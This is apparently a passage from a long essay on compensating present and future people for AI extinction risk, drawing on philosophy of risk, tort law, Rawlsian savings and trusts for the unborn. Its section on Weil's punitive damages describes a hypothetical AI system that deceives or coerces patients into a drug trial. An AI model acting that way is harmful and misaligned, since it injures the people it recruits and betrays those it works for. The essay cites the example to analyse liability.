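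The 2027 system resembles a trap on every path, because Ana cannot escape it anywhere on Earth. But she can still marry, study and change jobs as before, and each choice carries the same small danger. It is therefore hard to say how much control over her life she has lost.

Stephen Perry denies that risk is a harm. As *LEX LOCI 2013* presents his argument, in a world where earlier events fix everything that happens, someone with full information could divide the exposed people into those who will fall ill and those who won't. The illness sets back the interests of the first group, and the exposure does nothing to the others. Finkelstein replies that this division matters only if outcome harms are the only kind that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute. She is right that Perry can't assume this, but she still needs to show what the people who stay well have lost.

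Rowe makes a similar objection without assuming that the whole world is deterministic. Suppose Beth pushes a button that draws a numbered ball at random, and Adam will be shot if the ball is number 13. A perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come up. A guardian who looked after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that a risk of this kind does not interfere with Adam's interests, though imposing it may still be wrong.

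Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that risk itself reduces well-being, by frustrating a preference or limiting autonomy, from the claim that risk has harmful effects. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, accepts that most writers side with Perry but defends the view that an unwanted risk can harm the person exposed to it. On that view, Ben may have a complaint even if he lives to ninety, but only if he wanted not to live in danger.

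If Finkelstein or Zhou is right, Ana has lost something. Ben's claim still faces its original difficulty, because the release did not expose him to more danger than he would otherwise have faced. Treating risk as a harm mainly supports his claim about decisions to keep the system running after his conception.

On Kumar's account, an unjustified danger can wrong Ben without making him worse off, provided that he comes to exist. Even a very small risk can be unjustifiable. If a man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger's head, the stranger's chance of dying is one in 600,000. That is lower than many risks people accept every day, but the man has no good reason to impose it.

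*Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall 2011) suggests another complaint that people could make without having suffered a loss. Rendall imagines a country that builds nuclear weapons, enjoys eight generations of peace and then suffers a war that ruins life for everyone born later. Those people would not have existed without the weapons, but Rendall thinks their ancestors still took more than a fair share of the benefits. He compares this with a doctor who exploits a patient by overcharging for a life-saving operation, even though the patient gains more from it than the doctor does.

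On Rendall's argument, even if the war never came, later generations could still say that their ancestors had enjoyed the gains and passed on the danger. Ben could say the same about a developer that kept $40 billion. Rendall's argument requires only that the developer take too much, whereas some exploitation arguments require that it make use of Ben. But the complaint is weaker if Ben's life is rich because of the system.

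### What courts do when nothing has happened

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, usually offers Ben nothing. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of a tort claim. (This is not Stephen Perry.)

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The United States Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to seek damages because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. It did not allow 6,332 others to do so because the company had not sent out their misleading files. The majority compared them to a woman who drives ahead of a reckless driver and gets home safely.

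The judges also observed that time eventually shows whether a risk turns into an injury, and that the injury can then support a claim. That is a reasonable answer to someone with a misleading credit file, but not to Ana, who could never bring the later claim. The court left room for orders to prevent a sufficiently imminent and substantial harm, so she might have a better chance if she asked a judge to stop the system instead of asking for money.

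Other American courts have reached different results in suits over products with defects that have not yet caused an injury. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, describes these courts as hopelessly divided and says that plaintiffs look for one likely to favor them. Scheuerman argues that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and that neither utilitarian considerations nor justice supports making private parties pay for it.

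In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), a town landfill had polluted residents' drinking water. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused them damages for an unquantified increase in their risk of illness, but it let them recover the cost of regular medical tests. By analogy, a court might order an AI developer to pay for independent monitoring of its system even if it refused to award damages for the risk itself.

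The philosopher David McCarthy proposed a theory closer to what Ben needs, under which people are liable for imposing risks, not only for the injuries that follow. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with negligence law, where a careless driver who hits nobody pays no damages. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy's theory against this criticism.

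One way to reconcile the theory with ordinary practice is to treat the large payment after an accident as a substitute for many small ones, as in the case of the firm with the explosives. After an extinction, no one could make the later payment, so if imposing a risk creates a debt at all, an extinction risk is the clearest case for making people pay beforehand.

### McKinnon on security

Catriona McKinnon argues that an extinction risk is bad even if extinction never happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, from her 2025 chapter "Postericide and Intergenerational Ethics". She distinguishes her explanation from those on which the risk is bad because extinction would be bad. On her account, creating or speeding up an "extinction mechanism" undermines human security, and so threatens the goods people need for lives of value.

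*Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) defines an extinction mechanism as a process that could quickly reduce the human population or kill everyone. It defines human security as reliable access to basic goods, such as food, health care and freedom from violence. Human security extends over time, because freedom from violence today is worth little to someone who can't expect it tomorrow.

This helps to explain what Ben lacks in 2060. He has a high income and good doctors, but he keeps them only as long as the system does not kill everyone. His access to them is unreliable now, even if it lasts all his life. We can say so without describing a safer life he might have had.

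An asteroid could also kill everyone, so some unreliability is unavoidable, and the argument must separate serious dangers from remote ones. McKinnon borrows three conditions from Henry Shue. The possible loss must be massive, prevention must not cost too much, and people must understand how the loss would happen and see the conditions for it developing. When all three hold, Shue thinks we should stop worrying about the exact probability.

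That would be useful for AI, because experts disagree widely about the odds. But in 2017 McKinnon listed AI among the dangers for which there was far less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change. The evidence about AI has since improved, but nobody can trace the route to an AI catastrophe as confidently as scientists can trace the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. AI may therefore fail Shue's requirement that people understand the mechanism.

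McKinnon also prefers, with good reason, to treat security as a public good, from which people benefit because somebody removes general threats. Suppose most people freely decided not to have children and humanity dwindled. If each person had an individual right to security, everyone who stayed childless would be violating other people's rights, and perhaps their own.

Philosophers disagree about whether an individual can have a right to a public good. Even if Ben has such a right, money would not restore his security, for the same reason that it would not bring him up to the security minimum.

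McKinnon herself proposes a new international crime, postericide, which people would commit by intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She compares it to drunk driving, for which police can arrest a driver who has hit nobody. The University of Exeter's *Manuscript workshop on Postericide* (2026) lists AI "gone rogue" among the examples in her forthcoming book. A prosecutor would not need to find a victim, so the non-identity problem would not block a conviction. Deciding whether a convicted executive should also pay Ben would still require an account of what the executive owed him.

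### Paying before and paying after

Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2025) that one common form of contractualism gives the wrong answer about compensation. *Ex ante* contractualists weigh people's objections before anyone knows who will be hurt, so they discount an injury by how unlikely it is. *Ex post* contractualists give full weight to the objection of whoever will be hurt, as long as they can expect that someone will be.

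Endörfer uses an example from Kumar. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. An airline fund could pay each injured person $500,000, enough to make up for the injury, or pay everyone at risk $0.50 in advance and nothing more.

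Before the accident, both schemes have an expected value of $0.50 for Jeb. If the fund raises the advance payment to $1, someone who cares only about expected value will prefer the advance payment. *Ex ante* contractualists therefore have no reason to insist on paying the people who are actually injured. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, as he lies injured in his field, that he has already received his dollar.

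Kumar, who takes the *ex ante* view, thinks that the injured should have a claim. Endörfer considers several ways to support this and rejects them all:

- A duty to help people in need could provide for Jeb. If it required a full $500,000, it would also make air travel acceptable to *ex post* contractualists, and the *ex ante* view would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. If it required only emergency care, Jeb would still be much worse off than he need be.
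- People might fear being left without compensation, or dislike gambling, but a somewhat larger advance payment would make up for either.
- The fund could pay both $0.50 in advance and $500,000 after an injury. But then a payment of $1 in advance would be worth just as much beforehand, and the problem would return.

This is a strong objection for injuries like Jeb's, but extinction would leave no injured person for the developer to refuse. Paying Ana in advance and nothing later is not callous if no later payment is possible.

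Endörfer's preferred *ex post* view has its own difficulty with extinction. It gives full weight to a harm when the chance that at least one person will suffer it is close to one. Compare two dangers that each give all 8.2 billion people now alive a one in a million chance of death:

| | Separate accidents | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
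| Average number of deaths | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost 100% | 0.0001% |
| Full weight on the *ex post* view? | Yes | No |

Endörfer says that money cannot compensate for death, so the *ex post* view would normally prohibit the accidents unless stopping them would cause comparable losses. The view may allow discounting for the catastrophe, because probably nobody will die. Yet few people would think the catastrophe easier to justify, since it could end human history. This doesn't refute Endörfer, because he limits his argument to routine activities and doesn't claim to cover one-off gambles. But anyone applying his view to extinction risk would have to add to it.

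His objection still matters for AI accidents that leave survivors. Suppose the developer pays Ana $100 in 2027 to cover every danger its system creates, and in 2035 the system disables hospital equipment and leaves her unable to walk. It would be callous to tell her that the $100 settled the matter. An advance payment for extinction risk should not affect ordinary injury claims.

### Soares's proposal to pay for the risk in advance

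Nate Soares, who worked for years on technical AI safety research and now favours a worldwide halt to AI development, proposes that developers buy "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance pays victims when a company causes more damage than it can pay for. But an insurer would sell cover against extinction very cheaply, because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore wants developers to immediately pay each person they put at risk, as the price of taking the risk.

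The payment would rise with the danger, so reckless development would become unaffordable. Soares thinks it is a form of theft to take the profits of a gamble while others bear the losses uncompensated. He doubts the world could organise such a scheme, but offers it as a statement of what developers ought to do.

To put a figure on it, take a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone and the American value of $10 million for each death prevented:

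0.000001 × 8.2 billion people × $10 million = $82 billion.

That is $10 a person. At Jones's figure of $100,000 a person for a 1% risk, the first year of the hypothetical 2027 release would cost $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The developer's extra $40 billion would cover less than $5 a person, so a rule requiring full payment would amount to a ban.

Even $820 trillion may be too low. The $10 million figure comes from small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. It doesn't follow that one of them would accept $5 million for an even chance of dying, and some people would refuse at any price. The figure also comes from a rich country, and poorer people might accept less, but only because they need the money more.

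Soares describes the payment as a trade, which a person can normally refuse. Everyone faces the same AI system, so one refusal would block its release. A government could avoid this by setting the price itself, but people would then be compensated for a risk they had not agreed to take. Payment may not make that acceptable, as Caney argued about rights. Endörfer gives the example of someone who aims a six-chamber gun loaded with five rounds at a stranger's legs and intends to pay for any wound.

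Soares's proposal also has a loophole, because it would let developers pay partly with a share of the value they create. A developer could promise to share a tenth of its future wealth with everyone, hand over nothing now and carry on as before. If the catastrophe happened, the developer would never have to keep the promise.

Ben cannot bargain in 2027, and Soares leaves open whether and how anyone should bill developers on behalf of future people. A representative would have to guess how much Ben would dislike the risk. *Risk, non-identity, and extinction* (*Monist*, 2024) uses a version of the non-identity problem to argue against giving weight to future people's own attitudes to risk. If the early release leads to a generation of cautious people and the safer one to a generation of gamblers, it is unclear whose attitude to risk should set the price. A yearly fee, instead of a single one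 in 2027, would avoid part of the problem.

Investors might set a price instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds for extreme AI risks that ordinary insurers cannot handle. Buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and that money helps pay for the damage. The interest they demand would show how likely they think the disaster is. This could work for a failure that cost $50 billion, but investors would have little reason to demand more interest to cover a disaster that they expected to kill them.

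### Weil's punitive damages after a near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil would collect the money when a system causes a smaller accident that reveals a larger danger. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become ill. The company is lucky that the system revealed its faults in this way and not in a catastrophe. The patients could recover ordinary damages for their illness and punitive damages, an extra sum that punishes and deters, for the risk to everyone. Each patient's punitive damages would be

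*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

- *S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- *N* is the expected harm for which courts could never in practice award compensation, such as a one in a million chance of extinction multiplied by the value of what extinction would destroy.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages.
- *C*ₜ is the total expected harm from the company's conduct for which courts could award compensation.
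- *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the larger danger, it is 1. If they reduce the larger danger by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the harms for which courts could award compensation.

Suppose *N* is $82 billion and two patients each suffer $10 million in harm. The AI system deceived one of them about the drug, and precautions against deception would also have made a catastrophe much less likely. A faulty dosage calculation injured the other.

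| | Deceived patient | Patient with the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the injuries (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) | 50% | 50% |
| Link to the larger danger (*E*ₚ) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Link compared with the average of 0.6 (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages (*S*) | $68.3 billion | $13.7 billion |

The awards total $82 billion. A company that prevented only dosage errors would still have to worry about the rest of *N*, so the formula rewards it for reducing the larger danger, not just for avoiding lawsuits. Weil wants juries to estimate *N* from what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system, with help from experts who test AI models.

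The word "expected" in the definition of *C*ₜ greatly affects the size of the awards. If the injuries had only a one in ten chance of happening, the $20 million of injury had an expected cost of $2 million. Dividing by $2 million instead of $20 million raises the total awards to $820 billion, and with a one in ten chance of paying that, the company would expect to pay the intended $82 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done. The awards would then total $82 billion and the company would expect to pay only $8.2 billion, so this shortcut fits his aim less well than his definition does.

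American courts would probably refuse such awards under existing law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and the deceived patient's award is more than 6,800 times her ordinary damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. A legislature might be able to create a different kind of penalty, but it would still bankrupt a company that could not pay $82 billion.

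Even if the formula works as a deterrent, it does not compensate everyone at risk. The two patients receive all the money. Ana receives nothing for the same one in a million chance of death, and Ben would also receive nothing if he lived with the system. If the system never has a revealing accident, nobody pays anything.

### Counting lives that are never lived

The $82 billion leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. If each of those lives were worth another $10 million, and births continued at the 2025 rate of 132 million a year, the figure would grow quickly:

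| Lives counted | Number of people | Price of a one in a million risk |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.2 billion | $82 billion |
| Also births over the next 100 years | 21.4 billion | $214 billion |
| Also births over the next 1,000 years | 140.2 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Also births over the next million years | 132 trillion | $1,320 trillion |

Economists often give less weight to later costs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, counting all future births forever would add only about $44 billion, for a total of $126 billion. But Ramsey, Rawls and Parfit all rejected giving a person's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. The figure of $10 million per life is also doubtful here, because it reflects what living people will pay to avoid death, and there are no such payments for being conceived.

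Charging a developer more for extinction risk could make it more careful, but there is nobody to receive the additional money. If the catastrophe comes in 2050, Chidi, who would have been born in 2120, never exists and cannot be paid. If it never comes, he is born and has not lost his existence. He may have a complaint about living with the danger, but that is a separate complaint and calls for a different amount of compensation.

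Paying the additional money to Ana would compensate her for other people's lives. Under Weil's formula, the money would go to whichever patients the system had injured. If a jury included a million years of births in *N*, the two patients would share more than $1,300 trillion.

Ana may have a smaller claim of her own that depends on future lives. Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks many of us would lose interest in projects such as finding a cure for cancer, and perhaps in much of everyday life, because we value these things partly on the assumption that others will live after us. His asteroid is certain to hit, whereas a one in a million chance of extinction would not make Ana give up her work. But if she would pay $10 to remove the risk to her own life and another $3 to remove the risk to humanity after her death,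 a developer that compensates her for the danger should include the $3.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that causing extinction would also wrong earlier people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. If humanity survives, their sacrifices have not lost that worth, so on this argument they are owed nothing for a risk that never comes about.

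## How much of an AI windfall should go to later generations?

A society that grows rich from AI can spend the money on living people or save some of it for people born later. The best-known account of how to make this choice is the philosopher John Rawls's just savings principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which sets how much each generation should save for those that follow. The principle does not depend on anyone having done wrong, so it would apply to the AI windfall even if the developer had released a perfectly safe system.

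### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He calls this situation the original position and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. When these people decide how much to save for later generations, they also do not know which generation they belong to, so they cannot tell whether their society is poor and agricultural or rich and industrial.

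The veil alone does not give people behind it a reason to save. Rawls assumes they are contemporaries who look after their own interests. Earlier generations either saved for them or did not, and no agreement they make can change that, so they would do best by saving nothing. In 1971 Rawls avoided this result by supposing they are heads of families who care about their descendants. Each generation cares only about the next one or two, but together these concerns form a chain into the distant future. Finneron-Burns finds this ad hoc, because Rawls never explains why people behind the veil may care about their descendants but not about one another.

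Rawls later dropped the assumption. In the revised version, people behind the veil must choose a rule they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls credited this idea partly to Derek Parfit, according to *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024). Yet he never discussed Parfit's non-identity problem when he wrote about saving, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

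Rawls's principle has two stages. In the accumulation stage, each generation saves so that the society can eventually support just institutions that secure everyone's basic liberties. Poor generations save a small share of what they produce and richer ones a larger share. They pass on knowledge and skills as well as machines. The steady-state stage begins once the institutions are secure. Each generation must then maintain them and leave the equivalent of what it received, but it need not make its successors richer. Rawls did not think a just society had to be very wealthy.

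The revised rule still has a problem with the first generation, which saves without having received anything. Picchio illustrates the choice with invented levels of wealth:

| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving that never stops | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

Someone who wanted to make the worst possible position as good as possible would choose no saving, because the worst position is then 2 rather than 1. Picchio argues that people behind the veil can reasonably aim for the best possible position instead, since the first generation loses little by saving and later generations gain a great deal. But the same reasoning favours saving that never stops over Rawls's two stages.

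It also seems to favour a rule that keeps every generation at 1 so that the last can be enormously rich. Picchio replies that people in Rawls's original position cannot picture themselves as the last generation, but accepts that a known end, such as an approaching asteroid, would require a radical revision of the theory. AI is a less definite threat than an approaching asteroid, but it makes the possibility of being the last generation harder to leave out of the theory.

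### Why a rich generation might save nothing

Economists have tried to make the principle more exact. In a 1973 review of Rawls's book, Kenneth Arrow described it as an agreement to leave a fixed fraction of income to the next generation in return for the same fraction of the previous generation's income. He asked why people would settle on a fixed fraction when they could choose one that rises with wealth. His question is a better objection to his own version than to Rawls's, because Rawls expected richer generations to save a larger share.

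Robert Solow explored a stricter rule in 1974, which aims to make the worst-off generation as well off as possible. The History of Economic Thought Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains that, without population growth or technical progress, the just rate of saving is then zero. If the population grows, a generation must invest enough to equip the additional people. For example, if ten workers have $100,000 of machinery each and the next generation will have twelve workers, the total must rise from $1 million to $1.2 million.

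Technical progress makes the result more extreme. If AI will make Ben's generation much richer than Ana's no matter what Ana's generation does, Solow's rule would let her generation use up some of the capital it inherited. Rawls had declined to apply the rule between generations, partly because later people can do nothing to help the first generation.

In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries (2008) accepts the first stage of Rawls's account of saving but not the second. Saving in the first stage burdens generations that are already poor, but it secures basic liberties sooner, and Rawls gives those liberties priority over wealth. In the second stage, once just institutions exist, Gosseries thinks justice should forbid a generation from leaving either more or less than it inherited. *Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) discusses both stages at greater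 length.

Suppose Ana's generation inherited capital worth $400 trillion, and an AI windfall would let it leave $410 trillion. Gosseries would give the extra $10 trillion to the poorest people now alive. He argues that if every generation did the same with its surplus, the worst-off people in history would be better off than under any other rule. He makes an exception for foreseeable disasters. If people today knew that an earthquake would strike the next generation but not their own, they would have to save to make up the difference. By the same reasoning, they might have to save for Chidi if they expected AI to be more dangerous in his lifetime, even if nobody was at fault.

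Gosseries's proposal works only if the $10 trillion is a surplus. If the developer owes part of it to Ben for endangering him, that part is not available for Ana's poorer neighbours.

The second stage may also be more demanding than it looks. A 0.05% chance each year that everyone will die threatens the institutions that Rawls wanted to preserve, so maintaining them may require spending on safety. Rawls's principle applies to one society at a time, so a country that still lacks reliable courts and schools may have to spend its share of the windfall on building them before it has saved enough.

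Someone might instead argue that Ana's generation should pass wealth on because it received so much from earlier generations. Gosseries notes that this argument has difficulty with the goods a generation invents, since no earlier generation had them. Advanced AI may be one of these goods. But companies trained their systems on text and discoveries that earlier people left behind, so living people can hardly claim the whole windfall as their own work.

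### Reiman's answer to the non-identity problem

In "Being Fair to Future People" (2007), Jeffrey Reiman used the original position to respond to the non-identity problem. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know which individuals they are, so none of them can support a policy on the ground that it would bring her, rather than someone else, into existence. They care about how well people live at each time, whoever those people turn out to be. If Reiman is right, the developer cannot defend the 2027 release by saying that Ben would not otherwise have been born.

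It is hard to decide who should be behind the veil. If only people who will actually exist take part, who takes part depends on what they decide, because under a rule against hasty releases Bea would exist instead of Ben. If everyone who could exist takes part, they may want rules that lead to as many births as possible, since most of them would otherwise never live. Finneron-Burns examines several versions and concludes that none both avoids the non-identity problem and produces acceptable principles.

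Reiman's idea can survive this objection if the people behind the veil represent positions, such as "whoever is alive in 2060", rather than particular individuals. It then resembles Kumar's argument about standpoints. But for Ben to have a claim to compensation, the people behind the veil would have to choose both a rule about what to leave those who come later and a rule that anyone who imposes a serious danger must pay those who live with it. They might well prefer a rule that forbids the danger.

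### Savings and compensation

How much a generation should save depends on what later people will need, while compensation depends on what someone did to them. So a generation might have to save for people nobody has wronged, as in the earthquake case, and someone might owe compensation to people who need nothing.

The non-identity problem is therefore a much smaller obstacle to savings. Unruh reports that Gosseries, in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2023), defends duties of distributive justice to future people even where breaking them would harm no one. Ben can receive a fair share of resources without showing that he would otherwise have had more.

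Savings face a different problem, which *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack, 2019) calls the mutuality problem. Many theories treat justice as a way to share the gains from cooperation, but people whose lives never overlap cannot cooperate for mutual benefit. This problem matters less for compensation, since a driver who hits a stranger owes her damages even though they have never cooperated.

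Economic growth pulls the two kinds of claim apart. At 2% a year, people are 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times richer after 50 years. At 5%, which AI might make possible, they are about 11.5 times richer. Suppose that income per person starts at $80,000 in 2027, that just institutions are secure, and that the system still carries its danger of 0.05% a year:

| In 2077 | 2% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
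| Income per person | $215,000 | $917,000 |
| Further saving that Rawls requires | None | None |
| Value of a year's danger at $10 million a death | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| The same, if the value rises in line with income | $13,500 | $57,000 |

The last row matters because richer people will usually pay more to avoid a given chance of death. If the amount they will pay rises in line with income, growth raises the cost of compensating Ben for his exposure and weakens any claim he has to savings.

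### Whether growth or knowledge can count as payment

Most of the growth would also have followed the safer release, so the developer could not claim all of it as payment. Suppose the economy would have grown at 2% for the two years of waiting and at 5% afterwards. Income per person in 2077 would then have been about $866,000 instead of $917,000. The developer could claim at most the difference of about $52,000 a year as a result of its haste, slightly less than the $57,000 in the table.

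This comparison is between the people who live in 2077 under each release, so it does not show that Ben himself gained $52,000. But if the developer counts his income as a benefit of the early release, it should also count the danger he faces as a harm. The growth also goes to people in proportion to their skills and property, and someone who never shared in it has received no payment.

Knowledge is a more promising form of compensation. In *Wouldn't Future People Like to Know?*, Hedberg (2013) argues that living people owe compensation for climate change and that passing on knowledge is a suitable way to provide it. He discusses preserving existing knowledge, researching ways to alter the climate, and reforming education. He thinks rich countries should do most of this, especially those that have contributed most to the problem. He accepts that no compensation people could provide would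 cancel the harm.

Knowledge has the advantage of not running out as more people use it. A $1 billion fund could give 100 million people $10 each or a billion people $1 each, but a published method for detecting deception in AI systems is as useful to each of a billion people as to each of 100 million. Producing such knowledge in 2027 therefore doesn't require knowing how many people will live later.

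However, each generation already owes the next much of its knowledge, which Rawls counts as part of the capital that people must pass on. A father who breaks his daughter's violin does not compensate her by paying for schooling he already owed her. Likewise, a developer should count as compensation only knowledge that goes beyond what justice already required and that it would not have published for its own benefit. The value of that knowledge also depends on how soon others would have discovered it. If the developer releases a medical result in 2030 that university researchers would have found in 2031, it has given people one year's use of it.

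Safety research comes closest to repairing what the developer did, because it reduces the danger itself. But it protects Ben only from then on, and does not compensate him for the years he has already lived with the greater danger.

### Dividing $10 trillion

Suppose that governments have collected $10 trillion from the AI windfall and must divide it between Ana's generation (the 8.2 billion people alive in 2027) and later ones. At the 2025 birth rate, another 13.2 billion people will be born over the next hundred years. For simplicity, everyone in the first group has Ana's 3.4% lifetime danger and everyone in the second has Ben's 3.9%. Suppose also that just institutions are already secure everywhere.

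| Rule | Ana's generation | Each person | Born in the next 100 years | Each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | $10 trillion | $1,220 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equal shares | $3.8 trillion | $467 | $6.2 trillion | $467 |
| Shares by exposure | $3.5 trillion | $428 | $6.5 trillion | $491 |

Under the savings rule, later people get nothing because they will have enough without the money. Gosseries would also object to paying each living person $1,220, since he would give all the money to the poorest.

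Equal shares make more sense if the windfall belongs to everyone. Gosseries mentions that Pennsylvania's constitution applies the idea of common property to obligations between generations, and one could argue that the inherited knowledge that made AI possible is common property too. But equal shares would pay people the same amount whether or not they were ever in danger.

The last two rules give similar results only because the system keeps running. If the operator shut it down for good in 2030, sharing by exposure would give nearly all the money to people alive in 2027, and Ben and Chidi would receive nothing. Equal shares would still pay them $467 each.

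All three rules have to say something about time. Economists often build a discount rate from two parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + (*η* × growth rate).

Pure time preference gives later welfare less weight merely because it is later. The second part of the discount rate reflects that an extra dollar usually matters less to a richer person, and *η* measures how quickly the dollar's value falls as people get richer. With no pure time preference and an *η* of 1, a dollar for someone living 50 years from now counts as 37 cents if growth is 2% a year, and as 9 cents if it is 5%.

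Arrow saw a dilemma. If every generation's welfare counts equally, living people should apparently save almost everything, because they are so few compared with all the people who will live over thousands of years. Discounting avoids this conclusion, but Arrow thought its foundations seemed arbitrary. In a later paper, Arrow observed that people discount their own futures, and in effect their heirs' welfare too, since some of their savings are for their heirs. This behavior does not show that a later person's welfare matters less than a living person's. Discounting because later generations will be richer is easier to defend, because the same reasoning would apply between a rich person and a poor person alive today.

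A discount for the recipient's wealth belongs only in the savings rule. If Ana owes a millionaire $100, she cannot pay him just $9 on the grounds that he needs the money less. Likewise, a developer that owes Ben compensation for exposing him to AI risk cannot pay him less just because he is rich. If it pays late, it may also owe interest.

The main problem with equal shares is that no one knows how many people will be born. If the division covers everyone born over the next thousand years, each person's share falls from $467 to $71. Over a million years, it falls to less than eight cents. Investing the later generations' share would help a great deal. At a 3% return after inflation, $3.5 trillion would earn about $105 billion a year, enough to give every newborn $794 for as long as the return lasted and births didn't rise above 132 million a year. The remaining $6.5 trillion would give each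 person alive in 2027 the same amount.

Savings depend less on the number, because each generation has to provide only for the next stage of its society. But Gosseries points out that if every generation keeps saving at a constant rate because others may follow, the sacrifice may end up benefiting nobody.

Under the exposure rule, governments do not have to estimate how many people will ever live. Each year they can pay whoever is alive for that year's danger, and they can stop when the operator shuts the system down. But $10 trillion is far too little to cover these payments. If a death is valued at $10 million, Ana is owed $340,000 for her 3.4% risk of dying, and her share of the windfall is $428, about an eighth of one per cent of what she is owed. If exposure creates a debt of that size, the whole windfall goes towards paying a small part of it, and no surplus is left to save.

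## Can money be held in trust for people not yet born?

Nobody can pay Ben his share of the windfall before he exists. Until then, someone has to hold the money for him and not be allowed to spend it on anything else. The usual legal tool for this is the trust, which families have used for centuries to leave property to grandchildren they would never meet.

### How a trust separates control from benefit

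A settlor creates a trust by placing property under the control of a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary or for a stated purpose. This definition comes from an international convention that Parliament brought into British law with the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*. Title to the property is in the trustee's name, but the property is a separate fund, not part of the trustee's own estate.

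In 2028, say, the developer transfers $50 million to trustees, who must divide it equally among the children born in a certain town during the 2030s and pay each one at 18. If there are 10,000 such children, each will get $5,000 plus a share of the investment return. The developer cannot take the money back if its plans change, and the trustees cannot spend it on themselves. Ben becomes a beneficiary by being born in the town during that decade, so nobody needs to know in 2028 who he will be.

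A trust also avoids the non-identity problem in one respect. If a trustee steals half the fund in 2029, the theft may slightly change people's lives in the town, and Ben may exist only because of it. He can still sue. The trustee must restore the missing money, so a court compares what the fund holds with what it should hold and does not ask how Ben's life would otherwise have gone. Edith Brown Weiss's planetary trust relies on a similar comparison for rivers and forests.

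But the trust works only because the developer had already given the money away. Like a payment that parliament orders, a trust can entitle whoever is born to money, but it doesn't show that anyone was owed that money beforehand.

### Who speaks for the unborn

When trustees and living beneficiaries disagree about what a trust requires, the outcome may affect people who are not yet born. Under England's *Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, a court may appoint someone to represent the unborn in a claim about trust property. Holmes (2025) explains in *Rep Sol instead of Rep Ben* that courts cannot always find a suitable representative. The trustee may then argue one or more sides of the case, or the trustee's barrister may present every side to the judge.

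American states often let a living person represent someone not yet born. The Maine Legislature's *PUBLIC Law Chapter 618* allows this when the two have a "substantially identical interest", and the unborn person is then bound by the result. The West Virginia Legislature's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest* has the same rule. In both states, it applies only to the extent that the two people have no conflict of interest. Where no living person shares the interest, rules published by the DC Courts require a judge to appoint a guardian ad litem, who protects the unborn person's interests in that particular case.

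If the trustees in Ben's town carelessly lost money in 2031, a child born there in 2030 could represent Ben, because both would want the fund restored. But she could not represent him in a dispute about paying out the whole fund early, because every dollar she received would leave one less for him. Dividing an AI windfall between generations creates the same conflict, so later-born people would need their own representative.

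Under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, an English judge may also approve changes to a trust on behalf of "any person unborn", but only if the changes benefit that person. Law Journals' *Swan & ors v Gibbs & ors* (2020) reports a case about a family trust that dated from 1943 and would probably have reached its time limit in 2050. The judge approved the proposed changes with one amendment. According to Oxford University Press' *Variation of trusts*, the changes included extending the trust's life.

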